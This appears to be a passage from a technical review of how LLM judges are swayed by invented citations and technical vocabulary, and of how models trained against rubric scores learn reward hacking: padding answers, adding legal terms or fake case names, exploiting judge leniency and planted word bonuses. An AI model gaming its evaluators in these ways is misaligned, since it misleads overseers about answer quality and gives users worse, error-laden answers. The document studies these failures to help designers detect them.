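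Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a framework called CALM that automatically introduces twelve kinds of bias. To test authority bias, they showed six judges 150 pairs of answers and had a model add an invented citation to one answer in each pair. Their printed example cites a non-existent book about comparing decimals, with an author, year and page number. They also had each judge repeat its comparison with nothing changed, to measure how much its verdicts vary anyway.

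| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after an invented citation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

ChatGPT changed its verdict on a third of the pairs when the citation was added, compared with under a tenth when the same test was repeated without it. GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict about as often in both cases, so the experiment shows no clear effect on it. The difference for Claude 3.5 could also be chance, because with 150 pairs each percentage has a margin of error of roughly five or six points (a little more for ChatGPT's one-third).

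These percentages count every changed verdict, whichever answer benefited, so a judge that marked answers down for invented citations would also score badly. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge explicitly favored an answer because it contained a citation, even a fake one, so at least some of the changes went in that direction, but the table can't show how many.

For every judge, invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models. A designer who tests only one format could therefore underestimate the effect of invented references.

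The pairs came from preference datasets, in which the two answers are often close in quality. Judges were generally easier to sway on these pairs than on factual questions where one answer was clearly better, though the two sets of pairs were used to test different biases. If the same holds for references, adding them would influence close decisions most.

### When references lower the score

Feuer and colleagues tried to use authority bias to raise a model's score, but the score dropped by about half. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. GPT-4o-mini judged answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

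The simpler method was to sort the benchmark's topics into eleven broad groups, such as cybersecurity or web development, and add a list of real, reputable references for the relevant group to the end of every answer. This lowered the score by 49%. A more careful method used five to seven references chosen to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text, as in a formal essay. This lowered the score by 48%. The judge often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for marking the answer down.

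These losses are relative to the model's original score, so a 49% loss would lower a 10% win rate by only about 5 percentage points. The loss is still large compared with another result from the same work. GPT-4o-mini lowered another model's score by only 13% when the researchers changed one important fact in each of that model's answers.

References did badly here, though they seemed to help in some of the comparisons by Ye and colleagues. The conflict may come partly from what each study measured. Feuer and colleagues measured whether the model won more or less often overall, while Ye and colleagues counted changes in either direction. Both results could be true of a judge that rewards some references and penalises others.

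The invented references in CALM also differed from the real ones in that each was a single citation made up to fit a particular answer, so it appeared to support that answer. The real references were more numerous and less relevant. A list for the whole of cybersecurity doesn't support any particular answer, and seven formal citations look odd in a reply to a programming question. Because of these differences, the results don't show that judges prefer invented references to real ones.

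The judge's instructions probably contributed to the loss. Feuer and colleagues print two judge prompts, and both ask for concise answers without unnecessary material, so a judge following either one has good reason to mark down a list of loosely related works. Without a version that adds filler instead of references, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the references and how much from the extra length.

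GPT-4o-mini may also have a weaker preference for references than the judges in CALM, which didn't test it. The type of comparison is a less likely explanation, because both experiments had the judge choose between two answers. A useful follow-up would give the same judge one relevant reference, one irrelevant reference and a filler sentence, first with the instruction to be concise and then without it.

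### Results from newer judges

Xu and colleagues had judges score single answers from 1 to 10, which is closer to how rubrics work. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had a model insert a plausible academic citation into each answer. They report results by type of cue only for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers an average of 5.84 and the versions with citations 5.86.

The effect varied by subject. The citations raised scores by 0.21 on biomedical questions and 0.18 on a broad test of academic knowledge, but lowered them by 0.16 on social reasoning puzzles. These shifts are small, but with a standard error of about 0.07 for each benchmark, they are probably not all noise. The average across all nine subjects is therefore an unreliable basis for testing a rubric meant for a single subject.

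Marking evidence as missing had a much larger effect. When the researchers inserted "[citation needed]" after the claims and added a note that no cited source supported them, the average score fell to 5.05. On the biomedical questions, it fell by 1.25 points. People who compared the marked answers with the originals rated them about equal in quality. So this judge barely rewarded citations but substantially penalized answers that were marked as lacking them. The experiment didn't test answers that simply had no references.

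Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and was one of the easier judges to sway. Its scores rose by an average of 0.24 points across five kinds of favourable cue, including citations, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. Stronger judges may respond even less to added citations, but these averages don't isolate the effect of citations. None of the judges had a rubric or an answer key. The default prompt only told them to be strict and to keep scores of 7 or more for exceptional answers.

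Gao and colleagues tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with detailed scoring instructions. Nearly all their altered answers scored lower than the clean ones. They report that an incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94, and a planted factual error lowered it to 4.00. Extra length lowered the score by only 0.34 points.

The fall itself is more believable than its size, which is hard to reconcile with how Gao and colleagues prepared the answers. They had a model revise each altered answer until GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-4o then gave the versions with references less than 4 on average. Different prompts at the two stages might account for this discrepancy, but Gao and colleagues don't explain it.

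Their choice of answers also made a penalty much easier to find than a reward. They picked the 50 questions from Chen's dataset whose clean answers had scored highest, so the scores had almost no room to rise. Because these answers were already good, the experiment shows how a bad reference affects a good answer, but not whether any reference helps a wrong answer pass.

Authority can also come from a label outside the answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of human-written answers to everyday questions and added a sentence about where each answer came from. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source. With the labels swapped and the text of the answers unchanged, it chose the first answer 44% of the time.

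A shift of 18 points in 100 pairs is fairly convincing. Smaller shifts in the same experiment, such as the 7 points between "human" and "unknown", are less so. If exactly seven verdicts changed and all favoured the human label, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But 20 changes in favour and 13 against would give the same net result, and chance often produces a split that uneven. The published selection rates don't show which of these happened.

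Dates had an even stronger effect. When one answer was labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer shifted by 30 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's shifted by 16. References usually carry a year, so the invented and real references in a paired test should have matching years. If the invented ones are recent and the real ones old, a judge's preference for recent work could look like a preference for invented references.

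The judges' explanations in this experiment never mentioned the labels and gave clarity or completeness as the reason instead. In the studies by Feuer and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, the explanations sometimes gave the references as the reason. A designer can learn something from an explanation that mentions a reference, but a reference may still have had an effect when the explanation doesn't mention it.

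Asking a model directly to check for bias works better. When Ye and colleagues did this with a separate prompt, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 each recognised the planted authority cue 84% of the time. However, that figure covers only comparisons that contained a planted cue, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A judge may also notice a suspicious citation and still let it affect the score.

### Technical vocabulary

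Vocabulary is harder to test than references because replacing a word can change the claim. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, naming a concrete item raised the rubric score, but that edit added new content as well as a new term. A test can isolate the effect of wording only if both versions make the same claims.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of the models that developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer, includes a prompt for a language model to replace specialised terms with common words that a non-expert would understand. Related prompts make an answer vague, then make the vague version precise again. Rewriting in both directions helps a paired test because any habits of the rewriting model will appear in both versions.

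The prompt for removing jargon doesn't ask the model to keep the length the same, though the one for removing vagueness does. Plain explanations are often longer than the terms they replace. "Hydrogen bonding", for example, might become "the weak pull between one water molecule and its neighbours", which also explains more. If the judge then preferred the plain version, the reason could be its clarity, its length or the added explanation. A designer who borrows the method should add an instruction about length and have a specialist check the result.

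Xu and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They had a model add a few scholarly terms to each answer while keeping its facts and logic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 5.84 to 6.01. It rose by about 0.3 points on each of three benchmarks, which covered common misconceptions, graduate-level science and broad academic knowledge. It rose by only 0.02 on school mathematics, perhaps because formal words add little to arithmetic.

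Because marks in this experiment were whole numbers, an average rise of 0.3 points could mean that about a third of the answers gained a full point. That would matter if many of them had been just below a pass mark. The average alone doesn't show whether wrong answers gained more or less than right ones.

A test can easily mix correct and incorrect terms, as one of the published edits shows. The original answer stated that moss and trees are typically found in a forest, and the scholarly version changed this to "are taxonomically associated with a forest biome". Taxonomy is the classification of living things, not where they live, so the new wording sounds more impressive but is less accurate. Preferring it would be worse than preferring a correct technical term, but the average score combines the two.

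Feuer and colleagues tested the reverse by having a model rewrite answers with as few different words as possible, avoiding synonyms and unusual words but keeping the meaning. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the model's score by 8%, compared with 13% when each answer contained one wrong fact. This comparison needs some care because the wrong fact could be a single reversed sentence in a long reply. Repetitive writing is also less pleasant to read, so the judge may have had good reason to mark it down.

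The same researchers asked four judges to score style and correctness separately and then give an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, while correctness scores had a correlation of 0.881. This is good evidence that style and overall scores rise together, but their definition of style included varied vocabulary, sentence structure, creativity and a friendly tone, so it is weak evidence about technical terms. Better models may also write well and get more facts right, which would produce high correlations without any bias.

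### What older graders add

Software that marks short student answers had similar weaknesses before anyone used LLM judges. Many of these systems learned from human-marked answers, so they could pick up any wording that tended to go with high marks. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to fool them. Filighera and colleagues (2020) reported that students often got higher marks by handing in a jumble of relevant keywords. Ding and colleagues (2020) tried random characters, shuffled words and machine-generated text, and found that even simple tricks could make the graders much less accurate.

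A later experiment by Filighera and colleagues (2024) is much closer to the paired test. They inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong student answers and got systems built on BERT and T5, two earlier language models, to accept them. Human graders rarely noticed anything suspicious. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues used a similar method in several languages that year and found that the weaknesses varied with the language and the question.

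The method carries over to LLM judges better than the results do. A designer needs to do the same thing, inserting words into answers known to be wrong and counting how many newly pass. But a fluent wrong answer like B is a more realistic threat to an LLM judge than a jumble of keywords or random characters. The judge would probably detect the jumble, because it works from instructions and general training on language rather than from a set of marked answers to one question.

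The experiments on LLM judges don't cover that case well either. Most start with good answers, or a mix of right and wrong ones, and ask for a preference or an overall score. None adds only correctly used terms, or only a reference, to a fluent wrong answer and then checks the judge's verdict on a single criterion that states the right claim. The newest judges tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also from 2025.

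A designer can run this missing experiment on their own rubric and judge. For each wrong answer, the judge grades the original text, the six edited versions and one repeat of the filler version, so 200 answers require 1,600 gradings.

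## What happens when a system is trained against the score

Reinforcement learning can find wording that sways the judge without anyone having to guess it first, as the designer of a paired test must. The model writes many answers that differ by chance, and training reinforces whatever the high-scoring ones share, whether that is better physics or the phrase "crystal lattice".

### How training finds cheap points

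The main experiments here all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge, or some other scoring function, gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

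The comparison gives each answer an advantage. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

In a hypothetical batch of eight answers to the ice question, all mention density and are clearly written, so each earns at least 0.4 under the original rubric. Two also use the term "crystal lattice", which raises their scores to 0.6. Those two have an advantage of about 1.6 and the other six have about −0.5, so the adjusted model will use the term slightly more often. The adjustment would be the same if the two answers had the density comparison backwards and the other six had it right.

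Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same whether the term is worth 0.02 or 0.2, because the spread shrinks along with the difference. Even a judge's slight preference for a scholarly phrase can therefore steer training when the answers in a group would otherwise score the same. Other differences between answers and the judge's inconsistency will usually weaken this effect.

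Which loophole a model finds first also depends on what it already tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems against judges that compared each answer with a reference. Some of these judges accepted a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. They defined a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting model produced it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about one.

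In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a nonsense answer that passes may be the only one of eight to earn a reward. This gives it an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each passing answer when seven of the eight pass.

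The starting model produced these strings so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning, and runs without that step showed no exploitation. Technical terms probably wouldn't require this step. A fluent model already uses them in many answers, so even a modest false-positive rate could lead the judge to reward them often during training. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered only strings that replaced a real answer.

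### Paying for citations, legal terms and length

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on a reward that ignores correctness entirely. For an answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(y) = 1.0\,\tilde{c}(y) + 0.7\,\tilde{l}(y) + 0.3\,\tilde{w}(y)$$

where $c$ is the number of citations, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. The tildes mean that each count is expressed in standard deviations from the original model's average, with a cap of three in either direction.

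A short program can compute this reward by counting, and no LLM judge takes part. The experiment therefore shows how training changes a model when the score rewards citations or legal terms, but not whether a judge would reward them.

The questions came from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, and all had yes-or-no answers. The prompt included an instruction to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The table shows the model's results, before and after training, on 320 questions that weren't used in training.

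| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Share with an answer in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy among those that gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |

All three counted features rose, and accuracy collapsed on all 16 tasks. Nearly all of the collapse came from missing answers. In one printed example, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about a contract's severability clause and never answered the question. That reply contained no citations or legal terms, so its extra reward came from length.

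It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. The accuracy of 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right.

A limit on answer length makes the missing answers hard to interpret. The model could write at most 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Answers averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and 250 over its second half. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, so an answer that ran into the limit was cut off before giving one. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of room. Retesting the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk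 left that for later work.

They also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to this kind of reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text with or without an answer line. Under that assumption, the reward is the same either way, so omitting the line gains nothing. To show that not answering scores higher, the proof compares long essays without a verdict with terse replies such as "Answer: Yes", which abandons the assumption. The essay scores higher because it is long, and adding a verdict would raise its reward very slightly, since the two extra words count towards its length.

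The token limit matters because a model has to stop writing to finish with a verdict, and stopping early loses some of the reward for length. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated in the proof. Nothing in the reward favors keeping the answer line, so any other training pressure can remove it.

A small bonus for correctness wouldn't necessarily bring back short, direct answers. In Sahoo and Shenk's figures, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average late in training was about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than two points to match that average. They also suggest asking for the verdict first and stopping the reward for length before responses reach the token limit. Both changes are much easier to make.

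Their monitoring failed. They separately scored how authoritative each answer looked, but this score depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their citation check examined only the form of a case name or reference, and all 12 extracted case names passed, including "Boxx v. Long" five times. Scorers that learn from examples may also favour answers with more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, and it favoured the output of post-trained models.

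### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues used LLM judges and rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. The two runs shared all other settings, so a difference between them should come from the judge, although chance could explain some of it because they ran each setting only once.

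A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no part in training, so the model couldn't adapt directly to the panel's mistakes.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge now passed but had not passed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new passes, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

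$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is 1 if the judge newly passes criterion $i$, and $J_i$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that pass. If the judge newly passes four criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects three of those passes, the rate is 75%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise as the small one when GPT-4o-mini judged their medical answers.

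Some of the rise may come from inconsistent judging rather than better exploitation. A judge that scores similar answers differently will newly pass a few criteria by mistake at every check, even if the model has learned nothing. Once real improvement slows, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new passes. Inconsistent judging can't explain all of the rise, because GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off.

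Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

The panel members are also language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects an answer that GPT-OSS-120B passed,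 the panel may be wrong, so the exploitation rates for GPT-OSS-120B are less certain than the contrast with GPT-4o-mini.

In 21.1% of their false passes, the judges checked for the topic instead of the claim. This error belongs to a broader group shown in the table below. The examples about ice are invented.

| Error | Share of false passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the density comparison and the role of hydrogen bonds, and the answer gives only the comparison |
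| The judge supplies something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that ice is less dense, and the answer says only that water expands when it freezes |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | The criterion says that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules farther apart, and the answer says they pull them closer together |

GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the boundaries between categories are rough. Each category's share of the errors barely changed during training and was similar for the two judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many false passes as the other judge. Training seems to have produced more of the mistakes the judges already made rather than new kinds, so a designer who audits a judge before training can find most of the mistakes a model will learn to exploit.

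Some false passes reward true answers. In the second example, the statement about expansion is true, and the judge's only error is leniency. In the third, the model gets credit for getting the physics backwards.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three expensive models at every check costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign inside the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how probable the model found each answer with the rubric in view and how probable it found the same answer without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is the average of

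$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

The gap is normally negative, because the model assigns a lower probability to an answer written to the rubric when the rubric is removed. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes in much the same way with or without the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. In each run, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its reward was still rising at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to detect that peak. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

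The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, however. It measures how fully a model has learned the rubric's criteria, and the panel's score, which it tracks, is based on the same criteria. If the rubric requires the phrase "crystal lattice" regardless of what the answer says about density, a gap near zero means that the model has learned to include the phrase.

Much of a rubric score can come from knowing the rubric's criteria. Before any training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it was not. Training against GPT-4o-mini never raised the lower score above 0.38.

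### When even a strong judge prefers the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer. They had the three panel models compare the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the original model on 500 questions, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The published counts, which leave out ties, give about 86% and 82%.

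The panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers nearly tripled in length.

The judges that scored "without a rubric" still had instructions. They had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they favour the original model's shorter answers. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors. It gives a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more false claims, so a long answer can score lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is wrong.

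The result also depends on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared a model's answers from before and after similar training, without using a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1%. Preferences without a rubric are a useful second opinion, but they don't establish which answer is actually better.

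To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The table shows, for each type of item in the training rubrics, the share that answers met before and after training.

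| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists a number of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence items | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
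| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence items | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The 90.2% figure overstates the problem of empty vocabulary. More than half of it comes from items that this report counts as correctness criteria because they require a specific assertion, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Without those items, presence criteria carry about 41% of the weight in the training rubrics and 45% on HealthBench, which is still enough to raise a poor answer's score substantially.

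Disclaimers and topic mentions, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose by 35 and 23 percentage points, while specific assertions rose by about 13. This order is consistent with training picking up the easiest points first. The exception is style, where more than half of the answers already met the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence items and worse answers as a correlation. They compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence items made more claims in total (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had practically no relationship with presence items (−0.01), so the trained model's answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Readers may still be worse off, since they have to find the errors in a much longer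 text. These correlations can't show what would have happened under a different mix of criteria, because nobody trained a model on one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test. It trained a small model on medical rubrics and checked it against physicians' criteria kept out of training. The training-style score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It then repeated the training with the same criteria, word for word, but gave credit only when every criterion in a group was met. This recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the length of the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues point to therefore explain only part of the damage, because letting easy points make up for a missed essential one also causes some of it.

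### Planting a preference for particular words

An ordinary judge has many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by adding one known preference at a time in its testbed, CHERRL. The reward has two parts:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

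One judge scores the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. Another judge looks only for the planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5. Because the experimenters recorded both parts, they could see when the total began to rise while the clean reward did not.

They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer medical questions. When the planted preference was for specific words, the bonus went to words related to "empower" in the instruction task and to closing phrases such as "feel free" in the medical task. Other runs rewarded a format, a tone of blessing, or self-praise.

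The experimenters defined hacking as starting at the first training step where the bonus had noticeably widened the gap between total and clean reward and the planted feature was common among high-scoring answers. Both conditions depend on thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most frequent result with the full range.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) |
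|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the planted feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no relationship. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, meaning its odds were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so training for the real task initially discouraged it.

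Within each task, preferences with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces features that often accompany good answers, which gives the model many chances to collect the bonus. With only three preferences per task, this order would appear in both tasks by chance about one time in 36. How often the model used each feature at the start may also matter, as Lyu and colleagues found for nonsense strings. This fits two other runs, in which the model never exploited the tone bonus on instructions or the format bonus on medical questions. The experimenters think these features were too rare in those tasks.

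Technical vocabulary may be especially easy for a model to discover. In the invented group of 100 people explaining why ice floats, 48 of the 60 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones contained "crystal lattice". The odds of containing the term are 48 to 12 among right answers and 8 to 32 among wrong ones, an odds ratio of 16. This ratio is far outside the range in the experiment, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting an onset step. But the usual argument for presence criteria is that good answers tend to meet them, and the example suggests that this is also a reason to expect a model to exploit them early.

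Models trained with the planted word preference did worse on the task itself than models trained with the clean reward alone. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained on instructions scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the clean reward, and 27.3 after training with the word bonus added. On HealthBench, the medical model's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the clean reward but only to 44.4 with the word bonus, a loss of about two-thirds of the gain. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, showed almost no harm, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

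These losses are causal evidence, unlike the correlations from Mahmoud and colleagues, because the experimenters added the bonus themselves and kept a run without it for comparison. But the bonus was large, at half of the normal maximum score. In the test by Xu and colleagues, a few scholarly terms raised Llama-3.1-8B's marks by only about 2% of the scale. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.3 delayed the onset for the medical phrases from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. The experimenters did not test how a model would respond to a bias as small as 2%.

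The planted bonus resembles a presence criterion more than a judge's hidden bias. In the original ice rubric, an answer that uses the term "crystal lattice" gains 0.2 on the normalised score, regardless of the rest of its content. The designer wrote that bonus into the rubric, so the judge is applying the rubric correctly when it awards the bonus.

### Whether to repair the judge or the rubric

A stronger judge helps when the criterion is sound but the judge misapplies it. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced false passes. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubric is the more likely cause of the remaining loss. Even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

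Better criteria don't make up for a weak judge either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction, and a smaller judge that doesn't reason before its verdict used those rubrics in training. The resulting models earned high rewards from that judge and showed much the same reward hacking as models trained without the rubrics.

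Some problems need a new criterion, no matter which judge applies the rubric. For example, an answer may explain density correctly but bury the explanation under ten loosely related facts, and it will keep its score if the rubric doesn't penalize them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks hacking with a second, stronger judge that applies the same rubric. That judge can expose the training judge's mistakes, but it can't reveal that the rubric is missing a criterion.

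When one loophole is closed, the model may exploit another. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block a nonsense pattern in four runs, and the model exploited a different pattern in each. This is a reason to keep revising the criteria during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does so by showing a reviewing model groups of answers with their scores and asking it to write negative criteria for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share. The typical flaws named in the prompt include inflated length, formulaic openings and templated structure. A reviewer can recognise these without subject knowledge, but needs it to write a penalty for a false claim, such as that ice is denser than water.

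## Scoring each claim against a source

Claim-level scoring splits an answer into single factual claims, checks each one against a source, and reports the share that the source supports, which evaluators call faithfulness. If the source is reliable, the judge can correctly mark a claim such as "ice is denser than water" even if it couldn't do so without the source.

### From an answer to a percentage

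Sentences are too large to check as single claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The method therefore splits text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information.

Each claim then has to make sense alone. Answer A ends with "That is why ice floats", which should become "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." If the splitter shortens it to "Ice floats", the judge never checks the explanation. However, *DnDScore* (2024), a study of how to split and rewrite claims, found that claims rewritten to stand alone were more redundant because they included information from other claims.

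Next comes the evidence. The designer can supply a document, or a program can search for passages that bear on each claim. For the ice answers, the source is this invented textbook passage:

> When water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open crystal lattice, where they are farther apart on average than in the liquid. The water expands by about 9%. Ice floats because its density is about 0.92 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 1.00 for liquid water.

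The judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

| Answer | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ice is less dense than liquid water | Supported |
| A | Water expands by about 9% when it freezes | Supported |
| A | Ice floats because it is less dense than water | Supported |
| B | Ice has a hydrogen-bonded crystal lattice | Supported |
| B | The lattice packs the molecules more tightly than in the liquid | Contradicted |
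| B | Ice is denser than liquid water | Contradicted |
| B | Surface tension holds ice up | Not addressed |
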